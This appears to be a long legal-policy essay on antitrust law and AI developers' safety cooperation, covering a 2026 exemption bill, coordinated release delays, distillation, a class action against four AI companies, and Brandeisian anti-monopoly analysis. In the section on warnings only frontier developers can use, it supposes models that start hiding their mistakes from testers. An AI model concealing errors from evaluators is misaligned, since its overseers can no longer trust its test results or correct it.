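Even so, the purpose test could cause trouble for exchanges about distillation, the problem that did most to prompt the bill. Companies want to stop distillation partly because cheap copies take their customers. Suppose three developers share signs of suspicious accounts, and an internal email at one of them estimates that this will protect $500 million in sales. A plaintiff could argue that protecting sales was a more than insubstantial motive. The developers would reply that they shared the information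 only to stop a Chinese company from copying their models, and that the protected sales are a side effect. A court might well accept this, but a cautious lawyer could not promise that it would.

Under the July bill, a company would have to prove that its good faith and purpose were more likely than not, which lawyers call an affirmative defense. This protects developers less than the 2015 Act, which tells courts to dismiss lawsuits promptly if a company followed the rules. A judge usually cannot determine a company's purpose from the complaint alone, so a developer relying on the bill might have to hand over internal documents, and perhaps go to trial, before it could win.

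A company that receives information must use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. For example, it could send every warning to a small safety team and keep it from sales staff and product planners. These requirements apply only to the recipient, so the sender would apparently keep its protection even if its rival misused the warning.

The sharing clause does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. It would therefore not cover the engineers' line about how much the filter adds to the cost of each answer. Whether it would cover their line about the June launch is less clear. The 2015 Act also excludes customer lists and information about future competitive planning, but the July bill does not. The sponsors may have left out these exclusions because companies can hardly discuss delaying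 a model without discussing their plans for it. A developer that disclosed a launch date would still have to show that it did so for security.

The exclusion of boycotts matters for distillation. If one developer gives its rivals a list of suspicious accounts and each decides independently what to do, the sharing clause seems to protect them. If they all agree to refuse those accounts, a plaintiff could call it a boycott. The developers might then have to rely on the bill's other protection, which covers agreements that limit the use of AI.

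### Coordinated delays and the Justice Department's role

The other protection covers agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. The companies' only purpose must be to reduce a covered risk. Before they start, they must send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice identifying the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

Just Security describes a situation in which this might help. A recent executive order asked developers to let the government review new models for 30 days before release, though officials had reportedly considered 90. Suppose three developers are each willing to allow 90 days, but any that did so alone would lose 60 days of sales to the other two. Each would lose less if they agreed to wait together, but under current law the agreement looks like an output restriction. Under the bill, they could send the notice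 and begin the same day.

Just Security also suggests that companies could jointly limit the first release of a powerful model to trusted customers, so that Chinese developers would have to wait longer to distill it. The companies would need to act together because a copier needs access to only one of several comparable models. Meserole testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. Distillation therefore seems to be a real danger, but the proposal would also have rival companies jointly decide who may buy their best products.

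The bill does not require the Justice Department to approve a delay, and it sets no waiting period and no limit on how long a delay may last. The department must withhold the notice from the public and may use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. By contrast, companies that register a joint research project under the 1984 Act have their names and general objectives published. Keeping the technical details of a dangerous flaw secret makes sense, but it is harder to justify hiding the fact that competitors have agreed to hold back their products, which customers would want to know and newcomers might need to know.

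The attorney general could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies cannot prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose, or if the arrangement will probably increase the covered risks overall. For example, if American developers held back a model that finds software flaws, defenders might go without it while a foreign rival released something similar. But the attorney general could not stop a genuine safety delay merely because it had raised prices or left customers with worse products.

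The wording on delays is also broader than it needs to be. It covers agreements to limit "artificial intelligence", not just the companies' own models, and the ban on boycotts applies only to the sharing clause. Some AI developers rent computing power to others. As written, the bill might protect two such developers if they agreed to deny computing power to a smaller rival they considered unsafe, though they would still have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose. Just Security describes abuse as "highly unlikely" because of the safeguards, which seems too confident for this part of the bill.

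### Where the bill stands

At the end of July, AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed only its introduction in the Senate. Supporters had also tried a faster route through the annual defense bill. Congress treats that bill as must-pass legislation, so an exemption inside it could become law without a separate vote. On September 17, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense bill earlier in the year, before later negotiations.

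Congress had not enacted any such exemption when Gold's report appeared. If the July bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Amodei's waiver request

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He had long argued for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the safest, but he now thought this was not enough. His earlier position fits antitrust law, since the Supreme Court assumed in *Professional Engineers* that competition improves safety along with other qualities, but a call for rivals to slow down together does not.

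According to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026), Amodei thought rivals could hold some of these safety talks only if the government first gave them a narrow waiver. Congress would have to pass a law for such a waiver to also protect them from private lawsuits.

Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an exemption, though he supported federal safety requirements. He was probably right that companies could start sharing warnings and jointly testing released models without an exemption. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight. An agreement on the pace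 of development is much riskier, and Altman's willingness to go ahead without waiting soon became evidence in a lawsuit.

### Ferguson's doubts

Andrew Ferguson, by then the FTC chair, responded on September 15 at an event at Georgetown University. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) called his remarks the first public sign of how the Trump administration viewed the idea. Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the regulations would create barriers to entry that protect the companies already in the market. If an exemption then let those companies cooperate, he said, "everyone should be deeply suspicious".

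His argument is sound within its limits. Suppose a new rule requires $50 million of testing for each model. Four large developers can pay for it, but a startup may not be able to. If the four are also allowed to agree on release dates, they face less competition from outsiders and from one another. Either measure might be defensible alone, but together they could leave customers with few choices.

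The argument is weaker against an exemption that covers only warnings. Telling a rival about a flaw does not keep anyone out of the market, and a startup may benefit more than a large company because it has fewer people looking for flaws. Ferguson spoke about exemptions in general and did not address this case. He also presented his remarks as a personal opinion, named no company and noted that President Trump would set the federal government's AI policy.

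A senior American official was less definite, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That position is reasonable, but it leaves company lawyers about as uncertain as they were before.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would violate Section 1 and leave subscribers with less for their money. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and have asked for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

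The complaint presents Amodei's essay as an offer. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed his call for a slowdown. Chris Lehane then confirmed that OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The complaint, as quoted by Stan, says the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

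Public statements can prove an agreement, but these do not specify how long a slowdown would last, which models it would affect or who would check compliance. Executives can also agree that the industry should slow down without any of them promising to do it. Lehane described cooperation on safety, which might have involved only exchanging information. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if they could show that the companies had discussed a schedule.

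The plaintiffs also cite a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This helps their case because, if that pressure kept each company from slowing down alone, several slowing at once would suggest that they had an understanding. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down for its own safety reasons, and object only to collective restraint.

In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic made this decision alone, it did not violate Section 1. The plaintiffs could still argue that it was carrying out its part of the September agreement. The companies could answer that a developer that delays without waiting for its rivals does not need an agreement.

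The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and a jury could find against Amodei's company while believing everything he wrote about AI. Under *Gypsum*, a harmful effect on competition is enough in a civil case, and under *Professional Engineers*, the companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous.

The plaintiffs' use of the waiver request is more troubling for other developers. They argue that asking for a waiver showed the companies knew their conduct was coordination, and that going ahead without one showed intent. The second inference is fairer than the first, because a careful company that doesn't think it is breaking the law may still ask for legal protection when the law is unclear. If courts treated every such request as an admission, companies would stop making them.

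As of late September, the suit was a proposed class action, and the court had not ruled on whether its allegations were sufficient. To go forward, the plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, since similar behavior by competitors is not enough. They would eventually have to show that models improved more slowly because of the agreement, and put a dollar value on the difference. If ten million subscribers each lost just $1 a month for six months, the damages would be $60 million, which antitrust law would triple to $180 million.

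The July bill would probably not have protected the companies. It has no provision for past conduct, and it requires a notice about a specific risk before any coordinated delay begins. An essay calling for a general slowdown would not meet that condition.

### The "moat-digging" charge

In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business, is anything that protects a profitable company from competitors. Law360 reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which is much broader than the waiver for certain discussions in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from an anti-monopoly perspective in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, were harsher and called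 the request a ruse.

A slowdown by itself would not obviously keep new competitors out. If the four leading developers paused and nobody else did, a fifth company would have time to catch up. The charge makes more sense if regulation also slows the fifth company, or if the leaders control something it needs, such as computing power. A slowdown could still hurt customers even if it kept no one out, because the leaders would have less reason to improve their products or cut prices. The administration was therefore right to be wary of a broad exemption, though barriers to entry are only part of the reason.

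The charge is also hard to reconcile with what the administration promised in April, when it wanted to help companies coordinate against Chinese copying. The most likely explanation is that officials welcomed cooperation against a foreign competitor but not cooperation that would slow American companies down. The agencies could base workable guidance on that distinction.

### The Chamber of Commerce panel

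On November 17 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on AI safety in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The experts were asked whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities as ordinary cooperation or give it special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption, but many thought agency guidance would help.

They gave several reasons for opposing an exemption. One respondent said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expected a single statutory rule for all cases to turn out badly. A third worried that technology would make the statute obsolete or that short-term politics would shape it. This respondent preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it.

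For a company deciding what to share, that last advantage is also the main drawback. The agencies withdrew the health care statements and the 2000 Guidelines without replacing them, so lawyers have good reason to doubt that a new promise would last. One supporter of guidance also seemed uneasy about relying on the agencies, and wished for more confidence that today's enforcers would do better than Congress.

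The respondent who preferred flexible guidance also objected, more fundamentally, that if agencies or courts could weigh safety against harm to competition, they might soon be asked to do the same for other social and economic goals. *Professional Engineers* arguably already rules out such weighing. But the objection is stronger against judges and agencies than against Congress, which is entitled to decide that some goals matter more than competition.

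The panel is weak evidence of expert opinion. The Chamber did not name the respondents or say how many there were, and it quoted only seven answers. It also asked about slowing down or coordinating the release of new capabilities, the kind of agreement that carries the most antitrust risk. Someone who rejects an exemption for such agreements might accept one for technical warnings. Even the respondent the Chamber presented as willing to consider an exemption asked for "an exemption or guidance", so guidance alone might have satisfied that respondent.

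### Four remedies compared

The proposals of 2026 come down to four remedies, which differ mainly in whom they restrain.

| Remedy | Whom it binds | Speed | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | At most, the agencies that issue it | Months to write, then immediate | Exchanges that fit the wording but reveal business plans |
| Business review letter | At most, the Justice Department, for one proposal | Often months for each proposal | A harmless proposal that grows after approval |
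| Exemption | Agencies, private plaintiffs and courts | Perhaps years to pass, then immediate | Commercial delays presented as safety measures |
| Required disclosure | AI developers | Perhaps years to pass, then a fixed deadline | Rules that newcomers cannot afford |

Clear guidance would remove most of the practical risk of sharing an edited technical warning. The engineers' lawyer could approve one the same day they found the flaw, knowing that neither federal agency was likely to object. A private plaintiff could still sue, but would have trouble showing that the warning had harmed competition.

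A group of developers could seek a business review letter for a standing system, such as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and then send individual warnings under it. They would have to request the letter before they needed to send an urgent warning. FTC staff gave similar reassurance in 2010 to drug companies that shared safety audits of their suppliers. A letter could specify who receives a warning and what the sender must remove, which is more precise than general guidance. It would not help a startup outside the system, and members would need to ask again if they wanted to do something new.

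Several of the Chamber's respondents liked this route, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. In 1993, the agencies promised to answer hospitals within 90 days. A similar promise for AI would make letters considerably more useful, though still too slow for an emergency.

An exemption is most useful for exchanges that carry a serious risk of private lawsuits, such as discussions of how to counter distillation, where the companies have money at stake and the line between a joint defense and a boycott is unclear. Congress passed a statute 20 months after the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats, and AI may change a great deal in that much time. An exemption can also protect too little if companies have to prove their purpose after years of litigation, or too much if they can use it to hide an agreement that mainly serves their profits.

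Congress could reduce the second danger by separating the two halves of the July bill. Ferguson, the administration and most of the Chamber's respondents objected to coordinated slowdowns or to broad exemptions. Their arguments are much weaker against the half that protects warnings and technical help. If Congress also wanted to allow delays, it could require Justice Department approval, set an end date and make public that each agreement exists while keeping the dangerous details secret.

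Required disclosure does not depend on developers agreeing with one another. The engineers would report the flaw to a government office, which would remove the business information and warn every developer that might have the same problem, including companies that had never joined the Forum. Developers would also have to report flaws they would rather keep quiet about, whereas guidance, letters and exemptions only permit sharing.

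People who disagree about much else support this remedy. One of the Chamber's respondents wanted regulation before deployment, arguing that developers' own incentives had failed. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it withdrew the health care statements, has called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Amodei also proposed principles for AI legislation in November.

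However, a government office could be slow and might leak. If it published too much, attackers would learn how to exploit the flaw and competitors would learn about unreleased models. Ferguson's warning about barriers to entry also applies, because a reporting system that requires a large legal department would favor the biggest developers. Lawmakers could require full reports only from developers above a certain size and let smaller ones file a short form, while the office sends warnings to all of them.

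Disclosure alone would not produce a pause, because a developer that learns of a danger may still go ahead. If the government thinks developers should stop, it can order them to. Such an order would also bind companies that had refused to join a voluntary agreement, and officials rather than competitors would decide when it ended.

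## Brandeis's conditions and today's anti-monopoly view, applied to AI developers

Most of the remedies proposed in 2026 would let large companies cooperate more, which anti-monopoly writers usually distrust. Many of those writers claim Brandeis as a predecessor, yet he defended an information exchange far more detailed than anything Statement 6 allowed. He cared about both sharing knowledge and dispersing power, and the 2023 withdrawal seems more consistent with the second concern than the first.

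### Whether the withdrawal departs from Brandeis

There is a case that Brandeis would have had little reason to call Statement 6 "overly permissive", as the Justice Department did. The companies he defended in *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* were small. Brandeis (1921) counted 365 independent companies with about 470 mills in 18 states. Together they produced a third of the country's hardwood, so the average member produced less than a tenth of one percent. He thought it lawful for these companies to tell one another the price and buyer of every sale, whereas Statement 6 let competitors see only combined figures more than three months old.

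He also valued the spread of information for its own sake. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* connects his lumber dissent to his ideas about free speech, which he was developing in the same years. It pairs that dissent with his dissent in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), where one news agency had copied another's stories. Brandeis thought the courts should leave any ban on such copying to Congress.

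The argument that the withdrawal was faithful to Brandeis starts from his hostility to concentrated power. Adelstein, in *The Last Autonomist*, calls him the greatest opponent of industrial "bigness" and compares his ideas with those of earlier judges who supported direct limits on company size. Brandeis defended the lumber plan because he thought it helped small mills survive. Agri Stats, by contrast, served large processors and kept its reports from meat buyers. Brandeis accepted the Court's ruling against the secretive linseed oil exchange, so he would probably have supported the case against Agri Stats.

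But this reply justifies the lawsuits better than the withdrawal. Suppose eight rural clinics that employ a tenth of a region's nurses run a wage survey and post the results where nurses can read them. In a nearby city, five hospitals that employ all the nurses run their own survey and keep the results to themselves. Both surveys could have met the conditions of Statement 6. Brandeis's reasons support the clinics and count against the hospitals, but the agencies withdrew their promise from both. A revision closer to his thinking would have capped the participants' combined market share and required them to publish the results.

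### How neo-Brandeisian the policy was

The officials' anti-monopoly views only partly explain the policy. The Justice Department prosecuted the gypsum makers in the 1970s and sued the television station groups during Trump's first term. After Khan and Kanter left, their Republican successors continued the Agri Stats and RealPage cases and did not restore the withdrawn statements. Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said at Semafor's conference that his staff talk "every single day" about how to support the AI industry without allowing unlawful collaboration.

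Free-market Republicans can reach the same position for different reasons. Gail Slater, who led the division in 2025, criticized companies that claim to be national champions too important for antitrust enforcement. According to PYMNTS, she said their argument, taken to its logical conclusion, almost amounted to a call for "a de facto exemption from the antitrust laws". She rejected it because she wanted free markets to thrive, and did not appeal to Brandeis.

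Khan and Kanter differed from earlier officials in their willingness to leave companies without any safety zones for information exchange. Earlier officials had sued over harmful exchanges but kept the guidance in place. Even this difference has narrowed, since Khan and Kanter's Republican successors have been slow to replace the withdrawn guidance.

The withdrawal also fits poorly with one part of the anti-monopoly movement, which wants the law to allow more cooperation among workers and small businesses.

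### Antitrust as a decision about who may coordinate

The legal scholar Sanjukta Paul has developed the theory behind that view. Paul (2020), in *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights*, argues that antitrust law does more than promote competition, because it also decides who may coordinate. Its rules differ according to how the people involved are organized:

- Inside a single company, managers can set prices and output for thousands of employees. Paul calls this the "firm exemption".
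- Between a company and its suppliers or distributors, the law has become fairly tolerant of control by contract.
- Between competitors, it is strict, even if the competitors are small.

Paul concludes that the law treats concentrated control more favorably than cooperation among many independent people. Uber and Lyft, for example, set fares for drivers they describe as independent businesses, but drivers who agreed on fares among themselves would risk an antitrust case. She also notes that the FTC has pursued associations of piano teachers, skating instructors and church organists.

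Powerful companies coordinate with rivals too, and Paul accepts that this is more likely in markets with a few large firms than in those with many small ones. But a large company has other options, such as buying a competitor or controlling its suppliers, while small companies that want to stay independent can only cooperate. Brandeis made a similar point when he warned that the hardwood producers might merge.

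Critics call it inconsistent to demand tougher enforcement against large companies and more freedom for small ones. Paul replies that this is inconsistent only if the sole purpose of antitrust is to protect competition. If the law already permits some people to coordinate, she argues, letting piano teachers coordinate more needs no more justification than the current allocation of that permission. She also considers the permission a public resource, so the public may decide who gets it and on what terms.

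Her theory has an odd consequence for AI safety. Breaking up a large developer might otherwise appeal to an anti-monopoly reformer, but it would turn the developer's internal safety memos into an information exchange between competitors. Two laboratories inside one company can compare every jailbreak they find, and even postpone a model together, because a company and the divisions it fully owns cannot conspire with one another under Section 1. If different companies owned those laboratories, their engineers would need to consult a lawyer first.

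*Warren's Plan to Break up Big Tech* (2019) applies Paul's theory to a proposal to split up Amazon, Google and Facebook. It treats the question of who should have the right to coordinate as more fundamental than whether a breakup would promote competition. If an AI developer were broken up, the order would have to specify what the separated laboratories could still tell each other about dangerous flaws.

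Paul's theory shows that lawmakers have a choice, but not how they should make it. A large AI developer could accept all of it and still argue that the public should let it coordinate because it knows the most about the dangers. Brandeis's reasons for tolerating the lumber plan provide a way to test that claim.

### Size and power

Frontier developers fit Brandeis's size condition poorly. The Frontier Model Forum's six members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are among the largest companies in the world and, unlike a small rural mill, can afford to collect their own statistics.

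The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants the agencies to take size into account. In its response to their inquiry, a16z (2026) asked for safe harbors expressly covering AI evaluation and sharing information about misuse. It suggested using market share as a rough measure of power, along with the concentration thresholds in the Merger Guidelines. The firm invests in startups, so it has an interest in rules that favor them.

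Those thresholds use an index that sums the squares of companies' market shares. Six equal developers would score about 1,667, just below the 1,800 at which the 2023 Merger Guidelines call a market highly concentrated. If their shares were 30, 25, 20, 15, 5 and 5%, the score would be 2,200. A safe harbor limited to less concentrated markets might therefore protect the Forum's members one year and exclude them the next, even though jailbreaks would be just as dangerous.

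Brandeis might not have treated size as decisive, since he joined the majority in *Maple Flooring*. But unlike the flooring makers, who published their reports, the Forum does not publish most of what its members share.

### Openness

Outside developers and customers cannot see the warnings that Forum members send one another. This is a serious defect by Brandeis's standard, but he was writing about lumber prices, and publishing those does not help attackers the way publishing a jailbreak can.

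Developers could meet most of Brandeis's concern by disclosing their warnings in stages. They could send each warning to a government office immediately, as the hardwood association did with its reports, and publish it once the flaw is fixed. The Forum could also publish how many warnings its members sent each year and how long the fixes took, without describing any flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to his standard in 2025, when they published the results of testing each other's models.

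Openness is a bigger problem when developers share information about distillation, because part of their purpose is to stop competitors from copying their models' answers. Brandeis's dissent in the news agency case suggests he might have been wary of private companies restricting copying unless Congress had passed a law allowing it. The comparison is loose because the news agency had copied published facts, while a company that distills a rival's model usually breaks the terms on which it bought access.

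### Coercion

Forum members do much better here because their agreement lets them decide whether to report a problem and how to respond to a warning.

But some members may be so powerful that their friendly advice works as a command, which Brandeis also counted as restraint. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other AI developers and have invested in some of them. If one of these companies advised a dependent developer to postpone a model, the developer might feel unable to refuse. This is another reason to leave recommendations out of an incident report.

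An enforceable pause would fail this test because it would penalize developers for resuming work early, and Brandeis found no pressure of that kind in the lumber plan.

### Whether cooperation prevents mergers

The largest AI developers can draw little support from Brandeis's warning about mergers, because none of them would buy a rival just to learn about its jailbreaks.

AI developers also have stronger reasons to combine, such as the cost of computing power. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told the White House science office that technology companies' AI partnerships "act as de facto mergers" and can create single points of failure. If the institute is right, the industry is already consolidating for commercial reasons, and letting developers exchange safety warnings will probably not stop it.

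The argument is stronger for small developers. Suppose a startup with 20 employees cannot afford to test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. It might sell itself to a larger company that has a testing team, or become dependent on one. If it could use tests and incident reports from other developers, it would have one less reason to give up its independence.

### A closed exchange and an open database

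Small firms would benefit most from an exchange they could join. Suppose a nonprofit runs an incident database, free to any developer that registers and agrees to keep unfixed flaws confidential. The table compares this database with a closed exchange among six large developers.

| | Closed exchange | Open database |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives warnings | The other five members | Every registered developer |
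| What customers learn | Whatever a member decides to publish | A public report after the repair |
| Benefit to small developers | Little, until a member publishes | A warning at about the same time as large rivals |
| Opportunity for private deals | Greater, if the same few people meet regularly | Smaller, if the nonprofit's staff handle the reports |
| Risk of leaks | Lower | Higher |

The open database fits Brandeis's reasons much better, but its risk of leaks could be severe. If each company that receives a jailbreak has a 1% chance of leaking it before the repair, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 87% with 200. These figures assume that the companies are equally careful and that one leak does not make another more likely, but they show why a developer might refuse to put its most dangerous findings in a large database.

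The nonprofit could reduce the risk by sending different companies different amounts of detail. For the engineers' split-document flaw, for example, it could send every registered developer a general description so that each could test its own models. It would then send the exact requests that worked only to developers that found the flaw. Small companies would get less information at first, but enough to protect themselves.

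The federal government may build something similar. In October 2026, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and told an official, Emil Michael, to establish ways of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Collecting reports would teach officials more about AI accidents, but to meet Brandeis's test, the government would also have to send the warnings to small developers.

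### What anti-monopoly writers say about AI safety cooperation

In an article on Project Glasswing for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Madhavi Singh argues against closed cooperation. The project gave selected companies access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which Singh argues could give them an advantage over companies left out. For example, Google could secure its browser while a smaller browser company would have to wait. The project included CrowdStrike but not smaller cybersecurity firms. Singh also found it unclear how the project decided which companies ran "critical internet infrastructure".

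Her concern about the head start is convincing. Customers may reasonably switch to a safer browser, even if the smaller company would have fixed the same flaws given the chance. Jack Cable testified that software makers had left most of the reported flaws unfixed. This supports her point about small security firms, since some of those firms might have helped fix them.

Singh's legal argument is weaker. She says the program could amount to an agreed refusal to deal with outsiders, which might be illegal per se. But a company that decides alone who may use its product has not agreed with anyone to exclude the rest, and she gives no evidence that the partners helped choose whom to leave out. Many of the partners also operate in different industries. If JPMorganChase, a bank, tells Nvidia, a chipmaker, about a software flaw, that raises much less concern than an exchange between two banks.

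Singh also distrusts the reason for secrecy. She recalls that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as potentially too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms it feared did not follow. That precedent is a reason to check a company's safety claims, but Mythos had already found real flaws in widely used software.

She proposes a moderate remedy, which is for companies to seek a business review letter. She notes that the Justice Department expedited several during the pandemic for companies cooperating on medical supplies. A letter could limit how long the partners have exclusive access and stop them from using the model to improve their commercial products. It could also prevent their shared practices from becoming a standard that keeps out newcomers. This would address the head start better than banning the program, which would leave everyone's software less secure.

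Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao also distinguish between safety talks and an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley is a senior legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, according to Washington Monthly's *Daniel A. Hanley*. Hanley and Rao call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a structure for safety talks between developers until there is "real leadership in Congress and the White House". They therefore want the talks to substitute for government action only temporarily.

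That position has support outside the anti-monopoly movement. One respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standard-setting organization might be able to address safety concerns under existing antitrust law. Such an organization would fit Brandeis's reasoning better if small developers could join and customers could read its standards.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A leader that slows down alone gives up sales and may let others catch up, but it may keep its lead if everyone slows down together. This does not prove that Amodei is acting in bad faith, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the terms.

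The largest developers may also share an interest in restricting smaller ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks said tighter scrutiny could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The two companies may be right about the danger, but a safety exchange that included only them would get little input from developers who disagree.

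### Warnings that only a few companies can use

Brandeis's preference for small firms is hard to apply to warnings that are useful mainly to the few companies able to build the most capable models, whatever their size. Suppose one of these companies discovers that models above a certain level of ability start hiding their mistakes from testers. The other leading developers need to know before they train their next models. A startup whose model is far less capable cannot reproduce the problem, so telling 200 startups would add little protection and might help an attacker.

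This is the best answer to the anti-monopoly critics. A rule that protected only small companies would offer the least reassurance to the developers whose mistakes could do the most damage. Felstead, writing in Lawfare, considers it dangerous to deter cooperation in a field where competition already encourages companies to cut corners on safety.

But the answer covers fewer warnings than the large developers might like. Many jailbreaks also work on less capable models, so small companies need to hear about them too. Meserole's testimony about the shrinking American lead also suggests that a danger only the leaders face today may reach others within months. The leading developers could share such a warning among themselves and with a government office at first, then pass it on as other companies' models approach the same capability level.

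The answer also does not justify a joint pause, in which the few companies able to build these models would use their combined power to decide when customers get better ones. Their size would then be a strong reason to object to the pause.
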